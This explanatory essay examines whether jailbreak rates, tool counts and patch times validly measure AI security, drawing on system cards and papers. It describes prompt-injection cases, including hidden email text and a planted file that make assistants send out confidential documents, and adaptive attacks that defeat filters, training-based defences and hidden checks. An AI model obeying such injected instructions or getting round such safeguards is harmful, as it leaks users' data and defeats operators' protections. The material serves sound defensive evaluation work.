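# Do jailbreak rates, security-tool counts and patch times measure the security of AI systems?

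## What do jailbreak rates, tool counts and patch times measure?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence usually report its security in numbers. AI laboratories publish the share of test attacks that succeed against their models. Companies measure how many security tools they have installed, or what share of their computers run them, and how quickly they fix known flaws. Boards and buyers read these figures as evidence that an AI product would withstand a real attack. Whether the figures are good evidence depends on what each one counts and on how people attack AI products, which differs in some ways from how they attack ordinary software.

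### Models, systems and the ways to attack them

A language model is a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. An AI system is a model together with the data it reads, the software actions it can take and the permissions it has. The same model can be part of three different AI systems, such as a homework tutor, a programming tool and an assistant that handles a firm's mail. An attack on the mail assistant can do far more damage than an attack on the tutor.

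In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. For example, a pupil might get the homework tutor to write a whole essay even though its developer forbids that.

A prompt injection consists of instructions from an attacker that a model follows against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions, as when a visitor to a shop's chatbot gets it to drop the shop's script and answer in pirate verse. It is indirect when the attacker hides them in content that the model reads. A recipe page, for example, might contain a hidden line that makes assistants summarising the page recommend a certain brand of flour. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the test report that a laboratory publishes with a model) gives a more serious example. A user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox,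 and hidden text in one email makes the assistant forward a month of internal messages to a stranger. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

Models are vulnerable to this because they receive data and instructions through the same channel, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains. It defines a jailbreak by its aim, getting round restrictions on output, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, mixing untrusted text with trusted instructions, so one input can be both.

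In data poisoning, an attacker plants data in a model's training set, document store or memory so that the model later misbehaves. For example, if someone puts a false founding date for a town on enough web pages, the next model trained on the web may repeat it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, but other researchers also apply it to the documents a model searches. A backdoor is planted misbehaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a translation program might return everything in capitals only when a text contains one rare word, so a tester who never uses that word will miss the backdoor.

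Claude Opus 4.6 has no single level of security, because its resistance to injection attacks depends heavily on the system around it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. In a constrained coding environment, injection attacks failed every time, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

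The same article describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files in a user's folder. A planted file led the assistant to send confidential documents out through an internet address. The model made the mistake, but the documents could leave only because the system's sandbox allowed traffic to that address.

### Attack success rates

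An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of tries. To interpret one, readers need to know what the testers counted as a try, which attacks they used, and who or what judged whether an attack had worked. The simplest tests use a fixed prompt set, a list of attacks that the testers write beforehand and do not change in response to the system they are testing.

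Security vendors offer such rates as everyday measures. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, defines the jailbreak success rate in its guide *AI Vulnerability Scanner* (2025) as how often hostile prompts overcome a model's guardrails. It defines the prompt injection detection rate as the percentage of injection attempts that a system detects and prevents, and takes a high value to indicate that the input filters are effective. That is true for the attempts in the test, but for other attempts only if they resemble the tested ones.

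The laboratories' figures are more detailed, and they show how much a success rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 1,804 indirect injections, which the security firm Gray Swan selected from attacks submitted to its public contests. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In a separate coding test, Gray Swan used a stronger automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Of these attempts, 9.26% succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 78%. With Anthropic's extra injection detectors switched on, the results were 2.05% and 18 of 40. So 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 78% are all attack success rates for one model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study, examines how such choices about attempts and aggregation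 change researchers' conclusions even within one benchmark.

Laboratories also differ in what they disclose. VentureBeat compared the three largest American developers in early 2026 and found that only Anthropic published injection rates broken down by type of environment, by number of attempts, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without those breakdowns. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models but gave no absolute rates. Anthropic had dropped its measure of direct injection, arguing that indirect injection matters more to businesses. This made its results harder to compare with those in its earlier reports.

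Part of that comparison is already out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI added injection results to its system card for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate about 75 times as high. The two tests used different attacks, so the route of entry may not account for the whole gap. Still, a reader who saw only the first figure would greatly underestimate how often the model failed on indirect attacks.

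Readers tend to infer more than the testers counted. The Decoder, a news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. The same article gave an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the later Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported 4.8% after fifteen attempts for the same version of Opus 5. The rate more than doubled because Anthropic had changed the test between the two reports. It had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had begun to include answers from a fallback model that takes over some requests.

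Jailbreak figures are also easily read as measuring more than they do. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked a certain jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had prompted US export controls, so the figure mattered, but it describes resistance to one known technique. People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced that he had jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic worded its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 carefully in the September 2026 *System Card*, saying that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", which describes only the result of its search.

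### Tool counts and patch times

Inside companies, the chief information security officer usually reports security figures to the board. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says boards routinely see firewall blocks, vulnerability counts and patch rates, which are easy for security teams to produce but were not designed for governance.

Tool coverage is either the number of security tools in place or the share of assets, or of listed threats, to which a tool is assigned. *CISO Board Metrics* (2026), a template from the security vendor Ontinue, includes a typical example, the percentage of laptops and servers on which endpoint detection and response software reports itself healthy. This software watches machines for signs of intrusion, and Ontinue offers the percentage as a measure of "visibility + detection capability". The percentage shows how widely the software is running, but not how many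 intrusions it would catch or whether it would notice an AI assistant sending a message that the assistant has permission to send. For AI products, Mindgard similarly proposes "scan coverage", the percentage of a company's AI code that a scanner has examined.

Patch time is how long it takes to fix a flaw after it is discovered or disclosed. Companies report the median or mean, or they report patch compliance, the share of flaws they fixed before a deadline. Ordinary deadlines are 30 days for critical flaws and 60 for serious ones, according to AppSecure, a firm that sells penetration tests (attacks that clients commission on their own systems).

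These figures have uses. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in the web software Apache Struts that the company had left unpatched. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning reasonably argues that figures on patch compliance, repair time and coverage of high-risk systems could have exposed the gap earlier. AppSecure, which sells an alternative and so has an interest in the matter, objects that a company can close most of its tickets and remain easy to break into, because the few flaws left are the ones most useful to an attacker. Both points can hold, because a bad patch figure is much stronger evidence of poor security than a good one is of good security.

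Ali Nouman, a security specialist with a background in banking and retail, criticizes security dashboards in a 2026 article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers. He argues that counts of closed vulnerabilities, response times and deployed controls measure activity, and that their use rests on the assumptions that assets are stable and attackers are human. In his view, AI breaks both assumptions because staff adopt AI tools that nobody has recorded and the number of software identities with their own access rights multiplies. Activity can therefore rise while exposure rises faster. He wants boards to ask what percentage of AI use the company can see, how many of its identities are non-human, and which automated decisions nobody can audit.

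Bernard Brantley, security chief at the security company Corelight, told CSO, a trade magazine, that measures for AI shouldn't "differ from your standard metrics". His team had cut its mean time to remediation by 60% for part of its work by giving that work to an AI agent. This doesn't by itself show that an intruder would now find it harder to get in. Nouman's proposals also lack evidence. He writes that metrics "must predict breach probability", but he offers no data to show that an inventory of AI tools or a count of non-human identities, both of which he proposes, predicts it any better than patch time does.

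### Validity and the weakest point

Validity is the degree to which a number measures what it is said to measure. It sorts out these disagreements because a number can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. A patch time of six days is a good measure of how fast a team repairs flaws, but using it to measure how well an AI system resists prompt injection is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

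A jailbreak test can also be invalid because of its prompts, since answering a permitted question is not a jailbreak. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities, a category that OpenAI's policy prohibited. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova and colleagues call that finding misleading because the prompts did not accurately represent requests that break the policy.

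Security is harder to measure than most things because the attacker chooses where to strike. A manufacturer can test a random sample of light bulbs to predict how many will fail next year, since nothing puts extra strain on the weak bulbs in the way an attacker targets a system's weak points. Suppose an AI system has several routes of entry and an attack on route *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. A test produces the average *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where *w*ᵢ is route *i*'s share of the tests. An attacker who knows the routes and can reach all of them can choose the one with the largest *p*ᵢ, whatever the weights were. In Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, the overall success rate of 1.0% after fifteen attempts combined 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a graphical interface. More coding scenarios in the benchmark would have lowered the overall rate without making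 the graphical interface any safer.

Testers also usually lack a full list of attack routes. Anthropic says that any webpage, embedded document, advertisement or script could carry malicious instructions to an agent that browses the web. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find, and that each evaluation describes a model at one moment.

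### An invented assistant

Imagine a company that gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, searches company documents and can send messages. The security chief's dashboard shows the board three figures: 0 successful jailbreaks on 500 fixed prompts, 12 security tools, and a median patch time of 6 days.

All three figures can be correct without answering the board's main question. If the testers typed all 500 prompts into the chat window, they tested jailbreaks and direct injection but learned little about instructions that arrive by email. The twelve tools may protect laptops, passwords and the company network while none of them checks what the assistant sends. A median of six days means that half the repairs took six days or longer, and it would be the same if the slowest had taken a year. The median also covers only flaws that somebody found and fixed, and the assistant's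 tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email may never have been recorded as a flaw.

A larger number of failed attacks would provide only limited evidence of security. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, commented in June 2026 on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. Willison (2026) accepted that training models to resist injection seems to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

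The alternative to counting is attack-path analysis, which means tracing each chain of steps that could lead from something an attacker controls to the damage the attacker wants, and looking for steps whose removal would break the chain. For the invented assistant, one such chain starts with a stranger's email, passes through the assistant's search of company documents, and ends with a message that sends those documents outside the company.

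## When can an attack success rate be trusted as a measurement?

When all 500 fixed prompts fail against the invented mail assistant, the testers know only that those 500 prompts failed. The board wants to know how the assistant will fare against attacks that nobody has written yet, which has to be inferred from the test results. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the January 2026 paper mentioned above for its criticism of political test prompts, sets out when such an inference is sound. It deals mainly with jailbreaks, but most of its argument also applies to other attacks.

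Chouldechova and colleagues start with an example from clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors use these figures from the trial's patients to estimate survival among patients in general. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients were in the trial. Their paper reports mistakes of this kind in widely cited work on jailbreaks.

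### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate estimates a probability that testers define by making three choices. They choose a success criterion, which specifies the answers or actions that count as a success for the attacker. They choose a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. They also choose the attacker's conditions, such as knowledge, access and number of tries. The paper calls these three choices together a probabilistic threat model. They determine a true rate, *a*, which is the chance that an attacker working under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution.

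Testers can only estimate *a*. They use a list of prompts in place of the distribution, and a judge (a person, rule or model that labels each attack a success or failure) in place of the criterion. The rate they compute can differ from *a* because of the list, the judge or chance.

For the mail assistant, the board might decide that an attacker wins if a company document reaches an outside address against the user's wishes. The attacker's goals would favor the documents outsiders most want, such as customer lists. The attacker could send any number of emails but couldn't see what the assistant did with them. The 500 typed prompts are not a sample of such attacks, though their success rate may be a good estimate of some other quantity.

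Two correct attack success rates for the same model can differ greatly just because the attacker's conditions differ. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13% of them.

An attack success rate also depends on how the target is set up. In the test Willison discussed, the agent that withstood 6,000 attempts had standing rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email. The result therefore applies to Claude Opus 4.6 with those rules, and an assistant built on the same model without them might do worse.

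Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing for the claim at issue. Measurement validity requires that each rate estimate its own probability without systematic error. A larger sample doesn't help meet either condition, because it only reduces random variation. Accuracy is also not enough if the criterion for an unsafe answer makes no sense. In the paper's example, one could define an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such answers very precisely.

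### Many samples against one

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the settings controlling how a model selects words, without changing the prompt. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an established method. They concluded that their method was more effective.

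Chouldechova and colleagues went back to how the two figures arose. For each goal, Generation Exploitation drew 8 answers under each of 49 settings, which makes 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method got a single answer per goal. If each answer succeeds with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* answers is

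1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this comes to 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would score 98% under the count used for the new method and 1% under the count used for the old one. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but comparing 0.89 with 0.31 doesn't show whether it is. The paper suggests a fairer comparison that also gives the older method 392 tries, taken from the 500 candidate attacks its search produces for each goal.

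The paper also reports an experiment on whether the settings themselves affected the results. The researchers reran the original 100 prompts on Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 answers to each prompt under every setting. On the 13B model, about 20% of single answers succeeded, and that rate barely changed except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random.

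An invented case shows how both can be true. Under one setting, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. Under another, every prompt has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. With one answer per prompt, the average success rate is 20% in both cases. With 49 answers per prompt, counting a prompt as successful if any answer succeeds, the first setting still gives 20%, while the second gives more than 99.9%. More random settings seem to have a similar but smaller effect by raising many prompts from practically no chance of success to a small one, which makes at least one success more likely over repeated attempts.

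A complicated jailbreak should have to beat simple repetition before it gets much credit. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 8 models, giving each method about 50 tries per goal. They gave the unaltered prompts only one try each, which succeeded on 31% of goals for Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 tries at a highly random setting, 83% of goals succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect that the judges would mostly agree. Most of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks on this model may have come from repeated tries.

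The same arithmetic applies to models newer than Llama 2, and the terminology can still mislead. "Top-1", a common label in jailbreak papers, can mean the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks worked. Other researchers use it for the success rate of the single best attack over all goals. If ten attack templates each work on a different tenth of the goals, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 10% under the second. In their survey of the literature, Chouldechova and colleagues often found the definition ambiguous and the calculation missing from the published code. Readers can't correct the comparison in such cases.

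### Test prompts that do not break the rule

Even if successes are counted the same way on both sides, the list of prompts can still fail to represent the goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of behaviour that the large providers' policies forbid. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, and in some categories between 80% and 94% did. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that some didn't violate the policies, which could explain the high rates without the models being very unsafe. One prompt in the adult content category, for example, was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

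They then compared each of the ten prompts on political activities with the policy OpenAI probably had in force at the time, which barred political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Answering one of the prompts would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden instead of telling it to do so, so a bare "yes" might count as a successful attack. Others are vague. Llama 3 took a question about campaign materials for various groups to be about marketing. When asked for persuasive telephone scripts, it produced a template so bland that the reviewers doubted it would persuade anyone. It refused the one prompt that clearly asked for a violation.

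Under this classification, an attack can properly score at most 10% in this category if only the clear case counts, and at most 80% if all seven borderline cases count as well. The rate above 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is possible only if the count includes at least one answer that broke no rule.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. If the rate is higher for political content than for violence, the model's safeguards might be weaker for political content, or the political prompts might only have been easier to answer. The comparison makes sense if both sets of prompts come from what users really ask. It would then show which category the model misbehaves in more often in use, but not that the model is more vulnerable there.

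### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Out of all attacks, a fraction *a* really succeed, and the judge flags TPR of them. The remaining 1 − *a* really fail, and the judge flags FPR of those. So, with one answer per goal, the rate that testers should expect to see is

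expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that two equally secure systems can look different even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Let *a* be 0.5 for systems A and B, and let the judge be right 80% of the time on each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 |
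| Expected rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. Reporting that a judge "agrees with humans 80% of the time" does not rule this out. Testers need the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate for each system, and preferably for each kind of attack.

If evaluators know the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each system, they can calculate the true attack success rate: *a* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For system A that is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Getting the TPR and FPR is laborious because somebody has to label a sample of answers from every system by hand.

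False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed, as is now the case for leading models on many tests. If the true success rate is 0.1%, and a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the expected measured rate is 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the reported successes are mistakes. Testers can correct these mistakes with little effort by reading the few flagged cases. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among thousands of answers that the judge marked as failures. Repeated attempts at the same goal also make a false alarm more likely. A judge with a 1% false positive rate that grades 392 harmless answers per goal will report success on 98% of goals, if its mistakes are independent.

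There is good evidence that real judges err unevenly. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose 2024 results the Microsoft paper cites, scored the same kind of attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models. They also noticed that both judges often mistook one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In another case from the paper, a judge that looks for set phrases found no successes for one jailbreak on any model, while a different judge found success rates of up to 43% on GPT models.

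Attack success rates are hard to trust partly because judges often lack a clear standard. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that the evaluation systems had no criteria specific to each case. Judges were asked whether an answer was harmful in general, without being told what a harmful answer to that question would have to contain. When the researchers wrote such guidelines for every question in their benchmark, the variance between evaluators fell by at least 76%. Because variance is a squared quantity, this means the typical spread between judges roughly halved.

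A shared guideline makes judges' ratings more reliable, but it doesn't prove the ratings are valid, since the judges will also share the guideline's errors. It does make the standard visible, so that others can dispute it. Injection tests may be easier to score. Logs usually show whether a document left the company, and a simple rule can check them. But deciding whether a planted instruction has slanted a summary is about as hard as judging a jailbreak.

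### From jailbreaks to prompt injection

A low jailbreak rate does not show that a model resists prompt injection, because the two threat models differ in their criterion for success, the attacker's goals and the conditions of the attack. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and the harm is often an ordinary action done for the wrong person. For example, a mail assistant is meant to forward messages, so its model could refuse every request for dangerous knowledge and still forward the wrong message, because nothing in the request looks dangerous.

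OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates its jailbreak test from its direct injection test. The fixed jailbreak test uses prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and measures how often the model refuses to give unsafe help. The direct injection test covers users' attempts to override system or developer instructions, so its score is not a jailbreak rate, although reports about the models tend to conflate the two.

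The scores might still move together, since a model that tracks whose instructions take priority should do better on all of these tests. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its "instruction hierarchy" training, which teaches a model to rank instructions by source, and lists resistance to prompt injection among the benefits. Its results for GPT-5 Mini partly support this. Training raised the score on conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95, and on conflicts between developer and user instructions from 0.83 to 0.95, but the score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. The improvement did not extend to every pair even within this family of tests, so it can't be assumed to extend from attacks in a chat to attacks through email.

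OpenAI's recent figures allow a more direct check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card of October 7, covers the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. Bao Yilong (2026), who reported its results for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn under a headline about jailbreaks, gives GPT-6 Sol's resistance as 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. For GPT-6 Luna the scores are 99.79% and 95.80%. Turned into failure rates and set beside the results for two other models, they look like this:

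| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% | October 2026 |

GPT-6 Sol failed on indirect attacks about 290 times as often as on direct ones. That multiple is shaky, since a direct rate that rounds to 0.01% could make it anything from 190 to 570. The comparison between models tells more. Luna did 21 times worse than Sol on direct attacks but only one and a half times worse on indirect ones. Sol and Astra have the same direct score, and yet indirect attacks worked about fourteen times as often on Sol. The Sol and Astra figures come from different cards, so the fourteen is approximate, but a buyer who chose between the two by their direct scores would have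 seen no difference at all. At 99.99% a test has hardly any room left to tell models apart, and OpenAI itself describes Astra's direct score as saturated. (The company has already moved on to a newer generation, with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appearing on November 17.)

An attack success rate measured on one set of indirect injections may not hold for another set either. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 of its contest attacks, and OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario. Repeated attempts alone do not explain why this is so much higher than the 0.21% in the internal test. Fifteen independent attempts at an average rate of 0.21% would succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios, and in fewer if the successes cluster in a few weak spots. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the attacks, the scenarios or the scoring. Astra's training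 likely contributed, because it used attacks from an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks in the internal test, so the low rate there may partly reflect that Astra has learned to handle the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce.

### What the rates are good for

Attack tests are still useful for their oldest purpose, finding flaws, where a single success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism because one example of misbehaviour proves that the misbehaviour is possible, however the prompt was chosen. The developer can then repair the flaw and keep the prompt to check that the repair holds in later versions. A fixed prompt set is close to ideal for testing the narrow claim that these known attacks no longer work.

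OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, show both uses. In 100 simulated runs, an automated attacker sent 16,600 malicious emails among a larger number of harmless ones, and none of the attacks worked. Human testers nevertheless found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. It says the agents still have known vulnerabilities, and that exploiting them typically takes considerable preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

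Zero successes in 16,600 emails is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the emails were not independent trials. One program wrote them all, and each run exposed a single agent to 166 of them. If they had been independent, a true success rate above about 0.02% per email would be unlikely. Counting each run as one trial gives only 100 trials, and an attack that succeeded in 3% of runs would still produce no successes in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

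The other reasonable use of an attack success rate is to compare versions, provided that the protocol stays the same. On the Gray Swan attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated rate was 27.0% and Astra's was 8.5%. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the comparison is fair if Sol had equivalent safeguards. In that case, it is fairly good evidence that Astra resists this population of attacks better than Sol does, though neither figure could show as much about security in general.

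A comparison on identical prompts can still be unfair if the prompts were chosen because they beat one of the models. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test from prompts by attackers it had instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it notes in the card that those models' lower scores are to be expected. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and each fails on its own random tenth of all prompts. A tester who keeps only the prompts that beat the older model will measure a 100% attack success rate for the older model and 10% for the newer one, an apparent tenfold improvement. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. That guards against a model having been trained on the test, but it does not correct for how the prompts were selected.

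Changes to tests can also make scores hard to compare over time. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models saturate them, which is sensible but means those tests can no longer track progress. Scores for a test with the same name can also differ between cards. On a refusal test for severe biological threats, the September card's later appendix gives GPT-5.6 Sol 0.943 and GPT-6 Sol 0.998, which would mean that unsafe answers fell by a factor of nearly 30. Bao reports 0.954 and 0.980 from the October card for what appears to be the same test, a drop by a factor of just over two. OpenAI warns that its comparison values may come from later versions of a model, and that changes in graders and datasets can make scores from different cards incomparable. Comparing a GPT-5.6 score from September with a GPT-6 score from October would therefore mix changes in the models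 with changes in the test.

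## Does a low rate on fixed prompts hold against an attacker who adapts?

A fixed test gets easier to pass over time, because developers train their models on published attacks or similar new ones, and vendors tune filters to recognise them. After a few rounds of this, a low attack success rate may show little more than that the defence has been tuned to those particular attacks.

The developers of the invented mail assistant could tune a filter until it recognises 500 malicious test emails by their wording. An attacker who asks for the same thing in other words might still succeed as often as before. An attacker can also rewrite an email that fails, whereas the test reuses the same emails, and one that fails today will most likely fail tomorrow.

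An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train AI agents against injection, points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two abilities. An attacker may know how a defence works and design the attack around it, or may try repeatedly and revise the attack each time. Some attackers can do both.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early measurement of how much more often attacks succeed when they are written for a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of four simulated environments, including an office and a bank, where some of the data an agent reads contains injections. This version resisted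 previously tested attacks much better than the one before it, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers developed the new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so they did not fit the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare without knowing the details of the victim's setup.

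### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports a much broader test, covering twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with fixed attacks or general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence.

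For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best and tuned it. They drew on four families:

- Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would help, so they need access to its internals.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and its training rewards the ones that succeed.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates and have a language model vary the most promising.
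- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposes candidates, tries them, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better candidates. The researchers acknowledge that these methods weren't new. They wanted to find out what existing ideas could do when someone applied them carefully.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
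|---|---|---|
| Extra prompt text that stresses the user's task or warns against harmful requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers; every case tested for StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
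| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt got past Data Sentinel; 76% to 95% for MELON |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to disregard injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed against new ones. Only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave real resistance there, and only to the kinds of attack it generated.

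The result for MELON helps to separate two meanings of "adaptive": revising an attack repeatedly and knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about this mechanism and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so repeated revision accounted for most of the success.

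People did at least as well as programs. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The group succeeds in a scenario if any participant breaks it, so this does not mean that a typical participant outperformed the program.

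These rates aren't forecasts of how often real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, and the procedures differed, so they warn against comparing the defences with one another. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't make it a better filter than PromptGuard. They also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they were testing whether attackers could break each defence at all, not how much work it would take. In their view, a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. In the filter tests, the attack program could also see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would rarely see.

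Even with these caveats, the original near-zero figures are not evidence of security. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the results. The defences were the same ones that had scored near zero, and the main change was the attacker.

### Further measurements of the gap

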